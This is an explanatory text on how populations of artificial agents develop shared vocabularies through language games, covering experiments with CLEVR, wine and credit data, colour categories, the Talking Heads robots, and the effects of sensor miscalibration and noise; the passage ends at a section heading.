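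| After game | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pamilo 0.4 | pamilo 0.5 | – | – |
| 2 | pamilo 0.4 | pamilo 0.5 | tirudo 0.4 | tirudo 0.5 |
| 3 | pamilo 0.3 | pamilo 0.5 | tirudo 0.4 | tirudo 0.5, pamilo 0.5 |
| 4 | pamilo 0.3 | pamilo 0.6 | tirudo 0.4 | tirudo 0.48, pamilo 0.6 |
| 5 | pamilo 0.3 | pamilo 0.6 | tirudo 0.4, pamilo 0.5 | tirudo 0.48, pamilo 0.5 |

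All four agents would now call the red block "pamilo", including agent 3, which invented "tirudo". Agents say "pamilo" more often, so it succeeds more often, and each success raises its score and slightly lowers the score of "tirudo". Agent 3 needs at least 20 successful games with "pamilo" to bring its score for "tirudo" from 0.4 to zero, and more if the two concepts become less similar. "Tirudo" could survive as a separate word if it came to mean something else, such as the block's size.

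Each agent knows only its own scores and the outcomes of its own games, and the program that draws the pairs doesn't choose any words. Which word wins is partly luck. If agent 3 had met agent 2 in game 3, "tirudo" might have spread instead. Agreement between pairs can become agreement across the population because the pairs keep changing. *A framework for establishing shared, task-oriented understanding in hybrid open multi-agent systems* concludes from studies of language games that agents never end up with exactly the same interpretation of a word. Their interpretations only need to be similar enough for the contexts in which they talk.

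The example also shows that inventors depend on others to spread their words. Each meeting with a listener that doesn't know the word lowers the speaker's score by 0.1, so five such meetings in a row would bring the inventor's score to zero. In a population of 10, an inventor could hardly introduce its word to all nine others alone.

### Results on three datasets

Botoko Ekila and colleagues tested the method on 85,000 CLEVR images (20 channels), laboratory measurements of 4,898 wines (WINE, 11 channels) and 284,807 credit card transactions (CREDIT, 28 channels). The agents played one million games on each dataset, and the researchers then tested them on objects that had not appeared in training. The table gives averages over 10 runs of each experiment, with two standard deviations as the spread.

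| Measure | CLEVR | WINE | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicative success | 99.65% ± 0.13 | 99.74% ± 0.15 | 99.67% ± 0.13 |
| Linguistic coherence | 93.86% ± 1.09 | 88.67% ± 1.92 | 87.72% ± 2.50 |
| Words in use per agent | 46.72 ± 2.45 | 52.67 ± 2.93 | 51.43 ± 2.49 |

A listener guessing at random would succeed about 18% of the time if all context sizes from 3 to 10 were equally common. Success above 99.6% means the agents failed in fewer than one game in 250.

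These baseline experiments tested coordination, not differences in perception. All the agents had the same channels and read the same values, so agents that copied one another's concepts would also have done well. The result shows that agents can reach agreement without copying.

Coherence is lower than success on all three datasets. On WINE, the gap is 11 percentage points, so in about one game in nine the listener understood a word that it would not have chosen itself. This is probably because several words often fit the same topic. If two words have nearly equal products of score and discriminative power, a small difference between two agents' concepts can make them choose different words, even though they still understand each other.

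Names for individuals leave less room for such variation. In an example from *PyFCG*, a Python toolkit for language processing, a population played a naming game in which each word stood for one individual, and ended up with just over one name per individual.

During training on CLEVR, success rose from zero to about 90% in the first 50,000 games and then climbed slowly to more than 99.5%. Coherence grew much more slowly. It reached about 90% after a million games and was still rising. Each agent plays in one game out of five on average, so 50,000 games amount to about 10,000 per agent. The learner with a tutor reached 91% success on similar data after 500 games. Its task was easier, since it only had to learn an existing vocabulary of 19 words, but the difference gives an idea of how much longer it takes to build a vocabulary from nothing.

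The number of words per agent followed an overshoot pattern, peaking at about 90 and falling to just over 50 by the end. At first the agents constantly encounter objects they cannot describe, so they invent words independently and adopt each other's. The score updates then favour some words over others. New words may also add to the peak by competing little at first, since agents barely penalise a word whose concept still has a very narrow distribution. On the test objects, the count fell further, to about 47, because some words were too specific to describe anything new.

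### Reading the agents' words

Since every concept is a list of numbers, a person can look up what a word means to a particular agent. One agent's "demoxu" depends on three size channels. When the values are converted back to pixels, a typical "demoxu" has an area of 1,344 pixels, with a deviation of about 77. Its bounding box (the smallest upright rectangle around it) has 1,574 pixels, with a deviation of 115. The object covers just under 1% of the image.

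A person can work out from these numbers why the agent mostly used the word for small spheres. The typical "demoxu" fills about 85% of its bounding box, which is closer to a perfect circle (79%) than to an upright square (100%). The concept does not include roundness itself, which may be why 27% of the agent's uses referred to other things. The three channels also overlap heavily. The images are all the same size, so the share of the image that an object covers is its area divided by a constant.

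The wine word "zapose" is easier to understand because its only channel is residual sugar, and people already think of wine in terms of sweetness. But it is much narrower than most everyday words. A wine with the typical 12.34 grams of sugar per litre has a similarity score of 1, while one with 13.7 grams scores 0.37 and one with 16.5 grams scores 0.05.

Words for credit card transactions, such as "bogezi", are hard for people to interpret because the data channels come from principal component analysis, which replaces the original measurements with new axes, each a weighted mixture of the originals. No one can translate a range on such an axis into "large purchase" or "bought abroad" without knowing what went into the mixture. The agents' success and coherence were still almost the same on CREDIT as on WINE.

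### Learning about wine without forgetting the blocks

Neural networks that learn a second task often forget how to do the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Botoko Ekila and colleagues tested for it by training a population on CLEVR for a million games and then on WINE for another million. After the switch, success and coherence dropped to zero and then rose as they would in a new experiment. The agents quickly invented many new words and gradually stopped using the unsuitable ones.

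| Test | Communicative success | Linguistic coherence | Words in use per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, after training on CLEVR | 99.61% | 93.75% | 46.41 |
| WINE, after further training on WINE | 99.72% | 88.13% | 52.40 |
| CLEVR again, after training on WINE | 99.60% | 93.72% | 46.36 |

The agents described the blocks as well as before, and they did as well on wine as agents that had only ever seen wine. The method has an advantage here because each word has its own concept and score. Learning "zapose" doesn't change the numbers stored for "demoxu", whereas in a neural network the two words would usually share many of the same parameters.

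The test was also fairly easy because blocks and wines have no measurements in common. The initial drop to zero suggests that the old words were useless for the wines, and a word keeps its score if it never becomes a candidate and nobody utters it. Agents would find it harder to keep their old words if the new objects had the same channels but different typical values, because the old words would then compete with the new ones and their concepts would shift.

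### Which rules produce agreement

The 2024 experiments varied the agents' sensors and surroundings but kept the rules of the game fixed, so they don't show which rules matter. Toquebiau and colleagues, from the same research group, removed some of the equivalent rules from a neural version of the game. Each of their agents has one small network for objects and another for symbols, and uses both to speak and to listen. The speaker chooses symbols by a smoothed form of discriminative power. After each game, the listener also trains itself to produce the symbol it just heard for that topic, which the researchers call imitation.

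In one experiment, 10 agents talked about photographs of celebrities, with 10 faces per context. After two million games, the researchers used new photographs to compare the full model with three variants. Agreement in the table is their population-wide version of linguistic coherence.

| Variant | Communicative success | Agreement between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| No imitation | 98.6% | 68.4% |
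| Half the agents only speak, half only listen | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| Speaker ignores the other objects | 38.1% | 15.5% |

Agents agree on words far more when they swap the roles of speaker and listener. When half of the agents only spoke, each speaker developed its own vocabulary, and the listeners learned all of them. Speakers never had to understand each other, so they had little reason to converge on the same words. Longer training didn't solve this. Populations with role swapping reached 95% success after about 500,000 games, with 74% agreement. Populations with fixed roles took about 20 million games to reach the same success, and their agreement was only 16%. Adding imitation to the population with fixed roles raised its agreement after two million games only from 13.8% to 18.9%.

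Among agents that already swapped roles, imitation improved agreement but slightly reduced success. Success depended most on speakers choosing words that distinguished the target from the other objects. Speakers that ignored the other objects reached 85% with three colours to choose from, but only 9.7% with 10 everyday scenes, where a random guess succeeds 10% of the time. This variant also lacked imitation and had an extra incentive to vary its symbols, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of word choice. The missing imitation cannot explain the drop, though, because agents without it still reached 97.9% on the same scenes.

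The neural game also scales to larger populations. The researchers trained populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on photographs, with two objects per context, until each agent had played about 100,000 games. As the population grew, success fell slightly, from 99.0% to 97.4% and then 95.9%, while agreement stayed between 91% and 92%. Agreement also made the language easier for newcomers to learn. A new agent needed about 10,000 games to learn the language of a population trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 when imitation had its highest weight.

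In another test, the agents played 10, 100 or 500 games with the same partner and learned from all of them at once, as is common in neural-network experiments. Both success and agreement fell as this number grew. This supports the rule that agents update after every game and then move on to a random partner.

These results fit the 2024 method's rules, but the neural agents lack that method's entrenchment scores and direct penalty for rival words. They also cannot invent word forms, because they start with a fixed set of 100 symbols. Each agent's random initial parameters give those symbols random meanings. In tests with sets of different sizes on the celebrity photographs, agents with only 10 symbols succeeded in 76% of games. Agents with 35 or more ended up regularly using 31 to 35, however many were available.

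### Single words, prepared channels and simulated pointing

Agents in both systems utter only one word at a time. Botoko Ekila gives the example of a scene in which neither "green" nor "cube" singles out the topic, but "green cube" would. An agent that cannot combine words needs a separate word for green cubes. The shapes, colours, sizes and materials in the CLEVR images combine into 96 kinds of object, which a speaker that could combine words would need only 15 words to describe. The agents used about 47 words and still almost always succeeded, because they had to tell the topic apart from at most nine other objects. Grammar was the next stage in Botoko Ekila's doctoral plan, and in 2026 Toquebiau and colleagues still listed longer utterances as a future extension.

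The second limit is that someone has to prepare the channels. Computer vision software measured the CLEVR objects before the agents received them, and chemists measured the wines. The agents learned which measurements matter but could not create new ones.

Gillain, Beuls and Van Eecke tried to remove this limit in a short workshop paper in de Boer's *AI in Language Evolution*. Their agents receive the raw pixels of small images. Whenever an agent invents or adopts a word, it creates a small neural network for that word's concept. A second network, shared by all the agent's words, turns the output into a score for how well the concept fits an image. The rest of the game is much the same, with scores for words and penalties for similar competitors.

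Five agents played 25,000 games with images of handwritten digits, with one image of each digit in every context. On new images they succeeded in 91% of games, compared with 10% for guessing, and in 82% the listener would have chosen the same word as the speaker. With pictures of clothing and the same settings, the figures were 86% and 75%. These preliminary results are well below those on prepared channels, though the population also played far fewer games. The concepts are also harder to interpret. A concept over 20 prepared channels consists of 60 numbers, whereas each concept network has about 100,000 parameters, from which people can't read properties such as sugar content.

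The third limit is that the program only simulates pointing, so every correction a listener receives is accurate. Real robots would have to follow a gesture through a cluttered scene, and could confuse the topic with its neighbour. They would also have to divide the scene into the same objects.

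## Whether bodies, surroundings or conversation make categories agree

The agents that invented "demoxu" read identical values from identical channels and looked at the same kind of scene. Such agents might form similar concepts without talking and then need only to agree on names. Steels and Belpaeme (2005) tested this possibility on colour in *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language*. They wanted to design robots that could agree on words in places their designers could not foresee, such as a distant planet. They took no position on how people acquire categories.

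### Three explanations for shared colours

People who speak the same language largely agree on what counts as red. Nativists think this is because everyone is born with the same colour categories and only has to learn their names. Empiricists think that people learn the categories without the help of language, and that they learn similar ones because they have similar eyes, similar ways of learning and similar surroundings. Culturalists think these similarities still leave too much room for variation, and that people bring their categories into line by talking to each other.

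Comparisons between languages have not settled the dispute. Colour terms around the world tend to centre on similar shades, which favours the nativists and empiricists. But some researchers have found that the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea centre their colour terms on quite different shades.

Steels and Belpaeme simulated each position. Their agents looked at 1,269 Munsell chips, standard colour samples that anthropologists also use. For each chip, the program took a measured spectrum, the amount of light the chip reflects at each wavelength from 380 to 800 nanometres. It weighted the spectrum by three curves that describe an average person's response to light, then used standard formulas to convert the three totals into a point in the CIE L\*a\*b\* colour space. In this space, L\* runs from dark to light, a\* from green to red and b\* from blue to yellow, and the distance between two points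 roughly matches how different the colours look to a person.

Every agent had exactly the same perception, so any disagreement had to come from somewhere else.

Each colour category was a version of a radial basis function network, a small neural network whose units each responded most strongly to one point in the colour space.

z_j(x) = exp(−½ Σᵢ ((xᵢ − m_ji) / σ)²)

y(x) = Σⱼ w_j z_j(x)

Here *x* is the colour, m_j is the centre of unit *j*, and σ, which is 10 in these experiments, sets how quickly the response fades. The category's response *y* is the sum of the units' responses, each multiplied by a weight *w* between 0 and 1. An agent assigns a colour to the category with the strongest response.

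A unit with a weight of 1 responds with 1 at its centre, 0.61 at a distance of 10 and 0.14 at a distance of 20. Suppose a category has two units, with weights of 1 and 0.5, and a colour lies 10 from the first and 20 from the second. The category's response is the sum of the two units' weighted responses, about 0.67. A rival category with a single unit of weight 1 at a distance of 8 responds with 0.73, so the colour is assigned to the rival. Because a category can have several units, its region can be lopsided, which is impossible with a single typical point.

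### Learning alone from the same world

To model the empiricist view, Steels and Belpaeme had agents learn by themselves in discrimination games. These involve one agent and no words.

1. The program shows the agent four chips, at least 50 apart in the colour space, and picks one as the topic.
2. The agent assigns each chip to the category that responds to it most strongly.
3. The agent succeeds if none of the other chips falls into the topic's category.

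After a success, the agent raises the weights of the winning category's units, with the largest increases for units that responded strongly. After a failure, it creates a new category centred on the topic if its success rate is below 95%, and otherwise adds a unit to the category that best matched the topic. It lowers all weights slightly after every game, so unused categories gradually fade.

Ten agents reached almost 100% success within 1,000 games, where random categories would have given them 26%, even though their categories differed. The researchers measured the difference by "category variance", the average distance between two agents' sets of categories, which is 0 if the sets are identical. In five populations that learned this way, it was 9.2 to 9.8 within a population and 10.1 to 11.3 between populations, so agents' categories were only slightly more alike within a population than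 across populations.

This version of the test put the empiricist view at a disadvantage, because the program drew the chips evenly, while real surroundings contain many dull colours and few vivid ones. Steels and Belpaeme therefore repeated it with 25,000 pixels from photographs of animals, plants and landscapes, and another 25,000 from city scenes. The agents' categories became more alike but still differed considerably. As a check, Steels and Belpaeme also ran a standard clustering algorithm, and its categories had about half as much variance with the photographs' colours as with evenly drawn ones.

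The categories from photographs did not match human colour categories especially well, either. Their correlation with human categories was 0.615 for nature photographs and 0.580 for city photographs, compared with 0.562 for random colours, where 1 is a perfect match. Switching from L\*a\*b\* to another widely used colour space also moved the clusters a good deal. This is a problem for the empiricist explanation even when agents share the same surroundings, because a small change in how they represent colour changes the categories they learn. Human colour vision also varies from person to person.

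Steels and Belpaeme concluded that categories learned alone would diverge too much for communication. But they give no success rate for agents that first learned alone and then tried to name things, so they inferred this from the variance between agents' categories. Agents in other experiments have communicated well with quite different private meanings, as the users of "nuside" did.

### Inherited categories

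In the model of the nativist view, the agents' "genes" fixed their colour networks for life. The half of each generation that did best in discrimination games survived, and each survivor produced one mutated copy. A mutation could add or remove either a whole category or a unit within one.

Agents became good at telling colours apart within a few dozen generations, and nearly all of them had the same categories, because the descendants of a few successful agents took over. But separate populations settled on different categories, because any set that works can be selected and which one spreads depends on chance. All humans would share inborn categories of this kind only if the same genes had spread to everyone.

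Evolution also adapts slowly. When the researchers added four new colours to a set of seven, learning agents recovered after about two dozen games, while evolving agents needed about 20 generations, which would be at least 400 years for people.

Critics found this model of genetics crude because no known gene encodes a colour category. Steels and Belpaeme agreed that it was the simplest model they could imagine. The model still shows that selection can spread one set of categories through a population, but we can learn little about human evolution from how fast the categories spread in it.

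### Adding conversation

The culturalist agents played guessing games with much the same steps as the games of Botoko Ekila and colleagues, except that words and categories are separate. A word can be linked to several categories and a category to several words, and each link has a strength from 0 to 1. When a listener fails, it links the speaker's word to one of its own categories that singles out the topic, creating one if necessary.

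Success adds 0.1 to the link the agents used and subtracts 0.1 from competing links, while failure subtracts 0.1 from the link they used. Success also raises the weights inside the category, so conversation affects which categories an agent keeps as well as what it calls them.

Ten agents reached about 90% communicative success in 10,000 games. They could hardly have reached 100%, because some colours lie near a border where one agent's category ends and another's begins. The table compares category variance in the three conditions, each with five separate populations.

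| Condition | Variance within a population | Variance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 9.2–9.8 | 10.1–11.3 |
| Inherited categories | 0.05–0.40 | 3.7–6.3 |
| Learning with conversation | 0.30–0.55 | 3.8–6.1 |

The figures are easier to compare along a row than down a column, because the measure shrinks as agents acquire more categories. If two agents each double their number of categories and the distances between matching categories stay the same, the variance halves. The contrast between populations and individuals in the last two rows is too large for this effect alone to explain. The variance between agents that talked to each other was about a tenth of the variance between agents from different populations.

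Conversation also passed the categories on to newcomers. In a population of five agents, the researchers regularly replaced one with a new agent that knew nothing. Success held up when replacement was slow and broke down only when they replaced an agent every 20 games.

In a commentary on the paper, the vision researcher Wachtler called the effect of conversation almost trivial, because nothing in the simulated colour space holds categories in place, so any link between agents will pull their categories together. He is right that this makes the last row of the table unsurprising. The first row is more informative, because it shows that agents with identical eyes, learning rules and surroundings formed different categories. His objection matters more for people, whose visual systems respond more strongly to some colours than others, which could hold their categories in place without conversation.

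### Cameras in front of a whiteboard

The colour agents perceived perfectly, and after a wrong guess the listener always learned which chip the speaker had meant. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes a 1999 experiment without these advantages. In Paris, Brussels and Antwerp, pairs of movable cameras faced whiteboards covered with coloured geometric shapes. Software agents travelled between the sites over the internet and took turns using the cameras as bodies. Members of the public could create agents and teach them words.

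The software divided each camera image into objects and measured their position, size and colour, scaling each measurement, or channel, from 0 to 1. Agents formed categories by splitting a channel in half, and splitting the halves again when they needed finer distinctions. On the channel for horizontal position, for example, 0 to 0.5 meant "left" and 0 to 0.25 meant "very left".

Two agents' cameras never had quite the same view, so the agents could understand a new word differently from the start. In one game, the speaker invented "bagaxe" for the leftmost rectangle, meaning "very left". The listener's camera recorded the same rectangle as wider, so its size stood out most, and the listener stored "bagaxe" as "large".

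In another game, both agents already understood "puxedu" as "green". The speaker's software found two objects on the board, only one of them green, but the listener's software found three, two of them green. The game therefore failed even though the agents agreed on the word's meaning, and the listener then gave the word a second meaning, "wide".

Agents often communicated successfully even when they gave a word different meanings. For one scene, some agents used "tisame" for a light object and others for an object slightly right of centre. Both meanings picked out the same shape, so every game about it succeeded. Steels points out that the agents may not notice the difference.

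Agents discover that they mean different things by the same word only when their surroundings change. In an experiment with 20 agents, "va" had three stable meanings after about 1,000 games: a shade of blue, a low value for red, and a band of vertical positions. All three identified the same object. Around game 3,000, a new scene appeared in which one of these properties no longer identified the object. The meaning based on position disappeared, and the one based on red soon dominated.

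Agents could also replace a word this way. At first, most agents used "xu" for a certain range of green, though some linked it to red or blue values. When the researchers added a second green object, "xu" began to fail, and the agents replaced it with "fepi", which had the same main meaning but fewer competing ones. To reveal these differences, the agents needed scenes in which their private meanings pointed to different objects, and more games alone might not have been enough.

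Even so, the agents did not all come to describe scenes the same way. In a test with 10 agents, the coherence of their categories (how often they used the most common category for an object in a given scene) rose to 75%, while nearly every attempt to single out an object succeeded. Steels saw no reason to expect full agreement where several descriptions work equally well.

The public run lasted four months and included 400,000 games and just under 2,000 agents. The success rate generally stayed between 70% and 80% over the first 200,000 games, with occasional crashes due to problems such as bad lighting at one site. The agents created about 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but eight words accounted for about 80% of use. Four were for positions, such as "wogglesplat" for left, and four for colours or lightness, such as "kazozo" for green. Visitors' words also spread, sometimes with unusual meanings.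 Two days after Steels began correcting problems at the Paris site, he noted that "green" apparently meant red.

Early in the run, a programming error kept listeners from working out which object the speaker had pointed to, and the vocabulary broke down. After the team fixed the error, agents quickly built up a working vocabulary. This fits the idea that agents need feedback about what a speaker meant, but the team also improved the lighting, simplified the scenes and fixed other errors in the same few days, and those changes may have contributed to the improvement.

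### Many private categories under a few shared words

Agents can disagree about which channel a word concerns, like the users of "bagaxe", or about where to divide a single channel. Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto studied the second kind of disagreement in *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories* (2008). In their "category game", the world has only one channel, which can stand for hue and takes values between 0 and 1.

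Each agent starts with one category that covers the whole channel. In every game, two agents see the same few values, which differ by at least the smallest amount an agent can perceive. The speaker has to single out one value. If another value falls into the same category, the speaker splits the category halfway between the two values. With values of 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the new border lies at 0.4. Both new categories keep the old category's words, and each also gets a new word.

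The speaker then says a word for the topic's category. If the listener points to the right value, each agent deletes all other words for the category it used. If the listener fails, it adds the word to its own category for the topic.

At first, agents keep splitting categories and inventing words, until each has many narrow perceptual categories whose borders differ between agents. One agent's category usually overlaps two or more of another's, so as a word spreads between agents, it also comes to cover several neighbouring categories. The population ends up with a small number of broad linguistic categories, which its members largely share. This number stays small even if agents can perceive much finer differences.

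In the category game, conversation mainly decides how agents group their perceptual categories, so two agents can agree on where "red" ends without agreeing on how many shades of red there are. This supports a narrower culturalist claim than the one Steels and Belpaeme modelled, in which conversation reshapes the perceptual categories themselves.

The category game can also combine bodies and conversation. People notice smaller differences in some parts of the spectrum than in others. Baronchelli, Gong, Puglisi and Loreto gave their agents this uneven sensitivity in *Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns* (2010). Populations that never met developed colour terms about as similar to one another as those of real languages, and more similar than those of populations with even sensitivity. A perceptual bias too weak to fix any category by itself can thus explain the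 similarity between languages that was missing from the table above.

### How much correction learners need

The paper on colour appeared with commentaries from many researchers. Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, objected that colours are not typical of categories in general. Vogt and Smith (2005), in *Learning colour words is slow*, questioned the learning method. Guessing games depend on corrective feedback, which most researchers think children rarely receive when they learn words. Children also learn colour words slowly, and one estimate that Vogt and Smith cite is that they need more than 1,000 trials on average to learn "red", "green" and "yellow".

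Vogt and Smith proposed cross-situational learning instead. A child might hear "red" near a red cup and a blue ball, and later near a red car and a green cup. Neither situation alone is enough to identify the meaning, but both include something red, and over many situations the word will occur with red things more often than with anything else. Agents that track such patterns can develop a shared vocabulary without feedback on whether they understood each other.

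Vogt and Smith report that, in simulations comparing the two methods, agents in guessing games learned much faster and agreed on words considerably more often than cross-situational learners. Cross-situational learners also tended to have much more varied categories. They improved when their categories were similar to begin with, when they assumed that each thing has only one name, and when few objects were in view. Vogt and Smith considered the slowness a point in favour of their model, because it matches the slowness of children's learning.

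The agents in the colour experiment did not clearly learn faster than children. Ten agents played 10,000 two-player games, so each took part in an average of 2,000 before the group reached 90% success, compared with 1,000 trials for children to learn three words. However, the agents were also inventing the vocabulary, which a child only has to learn.

In their reply, Steels and Belpaeme distinguished between correcting someone's words and noticing that a request has failed. If a mother asks her child for a cookie and gets a doll, she will try to repair the misunderstanding, even if she never mentions the word. They also argued that agents with noisy senses may never get a vocabulary started with a slow method. They said that in their own robot tests, cross-situational learning produced categories that were not shared enough for communication.

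Both sides have a reasonable case because they explain different things. Children join a community that already agrees on its words, so they can learn from patterns alone. Agents that start without shared words have no such patterns to observe until some of them agree, and feedback helps them reach agreement.

### Convergence between large neural networks

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola give a modern form of the empiricist explanation. They argue that neural networks are coming to represent the world in similar ways as they grow and learn more tasks, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. On this view, images and texts are different appearances of one world, and a good enough learner would recover the same structure from either.

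Huh and colleagues compared networks by nearest neighbours. Suppose a vision network has processed about 1,000 pictures and a language network has processed their captions. For each picture, the method finds the 10 pictures that the vision network places closest to it and the 10 captions that the language network places closest to its caption. If two of those captions belong to those pictures, the score is 0.2. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language networks that predicted text better also matched vision networks better, but the highest score was about 0.16. They left open whether the gap between that and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

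Later tests have given mixed results on how far the convergence goes. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) translated between the feature vectors of different text networks without any matching pairs of texts to learn from. This is possible only if the networks arrange texts in a similar way, but they had all learned from the same kind of data, text.

Two papers from 2026 report weaker evidence of convergence between images and text. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues found that the match was much weaker in collections of up to millions of items than in collections of about a thousand. In a very large collection, the nearest neighbours of a dog picture are pictures of very similar dogs, so a high score requires agreement on fine detail. The remaining agreement was mostly on broad topics. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation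 Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that larger networks get higher scores on common similarity measures even by chance. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks still agreed significantly on which items are neighbours.

A shared sense of which colours are alike does not determine where one colour category ends and the next begins. Huh and colleagues report that the arrangement of colours recovered from patterns in images, and from patterns in text, resembles the human one in L\*a\*b\*, a colour space based on human perception. Steels and Belpaeme gave their agents the same space, and the agents still divided it into categories differently.

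If convergence were complete, agents would not have to build a similar picture of the world by talking, and a few objects seen by two agents might be enough to match their feature vectors. Convergence would do little to help them agree on word forms, because nothing about a colour makes "kazozo" a better name for it than "wegirira". It also would not settle the borders between categories. Robots A and B have identical tables of differences between the blocks, yet one could include orange in "red" while the other excludes it.

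Convergence also cannot supply information that an agent's sensors don't detect, such as the colours of the blocks for robot C, which can only weigh them. The evidence from networks trained on vast amounts of data does not apply directly to a small robot that learns from its own experience, because encoders that agents train separately can differ measurably.

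## What happens when sensors are miscalibrated, noisy or missing

The agents that invented "demoxu" all had the same 20 channels and read the same values from them. Botoko Ekila and colleagues also ran the experiment, with the same game rules and CLEVR images, on agents that perceived the blocks differently. Some populations had miscalibrated sensors, some had noisy ones, and in others each agent lacked some of the channels. Agents with identical sensors had succeeded in 99.65% of the test games, with a coherence of 93.86%.

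### Miscalibrated sensors

The program drew the agents' constant sensor offsets from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 for slight miscalibration and 1 for severe miscalibration. The channels run from 0 to 1, so an offset of 1 equals the full range.

Neither the small nor the large offsets made any real difference. Success was 99.62% with the small offsets and 99.61% with the large ones, and coherence was 93.48% and 93.73%, respectively.

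If an accurate sensor would read *x* for an object on one channel, an agent whose sensor has offset *b* reads *x* + *b*. When the agent acquires a word, it stores its own reading as the concept's mean, so the mean is off by *b* too. For every later example, the agent uses only the difference between the new reading and the mean, so the offset cancels out.

(x + b) − (μ + b) = x − μ

The agent therefore moves its mean by the same amount as an accurate agent would, and the mean stays off by *b*. The deviation depends only on these differences, so the offset doesn't change it. The similarity formula divides the difference by the deviation, so its result is also the same, as are the discriminative power, the channel weights and the penalties for rival words. If the program drew the same contexts, topics, pairs and word forms for an accurate population and a miscalibrated one, the two runs would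 be identical game by game. The small differences between the measured figures, at most 0.4 percentage points, come from these random draws.

Because agents exchange only word forms, the result was certain in advance, provided the program worked correctly. The result no longer holds once agents copy concepts.

In the earlier example, an agent's word "small" had a mean of 0.20 on the size channel and 0.60 on the hue channel. Object A had size 0.25 and hue 0.40, and object B had size 0.35 and hue 0.60. If a second agent's size sensor reads 0.3 too high, A appears to have size 0.55 and B size 0.65. If this agent learned the word from the same examples, its own mean for size is 0.50. The table compares its scores using its own concept with its scores using a copy of the first agent's.

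| Concept the second agent uses | Score for A | Score for B | Object it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own (mean size 0.50) | 0.345 | 0.145 | A |
| The first agent's (mean size 0.20) | 0.014 | 0.100 | B |

With the copied concept, A is seven deviations from the mean size and B is nine. Size therefore adds less than 0.001 to either score, so the choice between them depends on hue, even though hue has only a tenth of the weight.

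The offset also has to stay constant. Suppose the second agent has learned "small" from 1,000 examples when an engineer repairs its size sensor and the readings drop by 0.3. The agent's mean is still 0.50, but the right value is now 0.20, and the next example closes less than a thousandth of that gap. After another 1,000 examples, the mean would be 0.35, halfway to the right value, and the standard deviation would have grown from 0.05 to about 0.16. Botoko Ekila and colleagues did not simulate sensors that drift.

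### Stretched, bent and clipped readings

Rescaling a sensor's readings has almost as little effect as shifting them. If a sensor halves every value, the concept's mean and deviation are halved too, so an object is still the same number of deviations from the mean. The exception is a new concept, which starts with a deviation of 0.01 whatever the scale. This matters on channels with small values. For example, the typical "demoxu" has a deviation of only 0.001 on one of its size channels, so the concept started out ten times too broad there. The starting value has less influence as the agent collects examples.

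Nonlinear distortion does not cancel, because the average of the distorted readings differs from the distorted average. Suppose a word has a mean of 0.50 and a deviation of 0.05 on a channel, and the context contains objects at 0.35 and 0.63. An accurate agent picks the object at 0.63, which is 0.13 from the mean, while the other is 0.15 away. Suppose another agent's sensor squares every value. Its mean for the word is about 0.25, and it reads the two objects as 0.12 and 0.40. It picks the object at 0.35, which is now slightly closer. The agents disagree because the objects lie on opposite sides of the mean at similar distances. When one object is much closer than the rest, they would usually agree, so a mild distortion should do limited damage, but the experiments did not include such a distortion.

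Sensors with a limited range can do worse, because they make different objects look the same. Botoko Ekila and colleagues require every sensor to give values between 0 and 1, but they do not explain how the large offsets fit this rule. With a standard deviation of 1, about 32% of the offsets are greater than 1 or less than −1, which pushes every reading on those channels outside the range. If the program had clipped these readings to 0 or 1, about six of each agent's 20 sensors would have given the same value for every object, and success would probably have fallen, as it did when agents lacked channels. It did not fall, so the program presumably let readings leave the range or rescaled them. Physical sensors may not allow either. An overexposed camera, for example, shows a yellow block and a white one as equally white, and agents cannot recover the difference by talking to each other.

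### Noisy sensors

Sensor noise did more harm. Success fell to 98.40% when the random errors had a deviation of 0.1 and to 87.04% when they had a deviation of 1. Coherence fell much further, to 82.65% and 46.58%.

The program miscalibrates each sensor by drawing one error *e* that lasts the whole game. The error does not cancel when the agent subtracts a concept's mean μ from a reading, because the mean comes from many earlier games, whose different errors mostly averaged out. The agent therefore works with (x + e) − μ, where x is the reading without the error. The errors also increase the concept's standard deviation. If the readings for "small" would have a standard deviation of 0.05 without noise, errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 raise it to about 0.11.

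A listener that relies on size alone and has a mean of 0.20 for "small" should choose an object of size 0.25 over one of size 0.35. With an error of −0.12, it reads the sizes as 0.13 and 0.23, so the larger object looks more typical. Any error below −0.10 has this effect. The table shows how often the listener would choose the larger of two objects for this reason.

| Sizes of the two objects | Errors with a deviation of 0.1 | Errors with a deviation of 1 |
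|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.35 | 16% | 46% |
| 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.1% | 38% |

Small errors therefore cause trouble mainly when objects are nearly alike in the feature being described, and speakers tend to avoid describing such features. If two objects are close in size but far apart in colour, a speaker will probably use a colour word. Noise also has less effect on concepts that use several channels, because the channels' errors are independent and tend to offset one another. These two effects are probably why the population lost little more than one percentage point of success at the lower noise level.

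The result at the higher noise level is harder to understand. In the table, a listener using one channel goes wrong more than a third of the time when errors are as wide as the whole scale, even with two very different objects. The real games had 3 to 10 objects, and the speaker's readings were noisy too. Combining channels would help, but 87% still seems high. The deviation of 1 may refer to a different scale from the readings, so it is safer to treat the two conditions as low and high noise than as exact amounts.

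Coherence suffers more than success because errors affect the choice of a word more than its interpretation. Several words often have nearly equal discriminative power for the same topic, and every error changes that power, so the same agent might call the same block "demoxu" in one game and something else in the next. The listener only has to find the object that fits the word best, and the topic often fits much better than the other objects. Since coherence without success is impossible here, the gap between 87.04% success and 46.58% coherence means that in about four games out of ten the listener understood a word that it would not have used itself.

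### Agents with different channels

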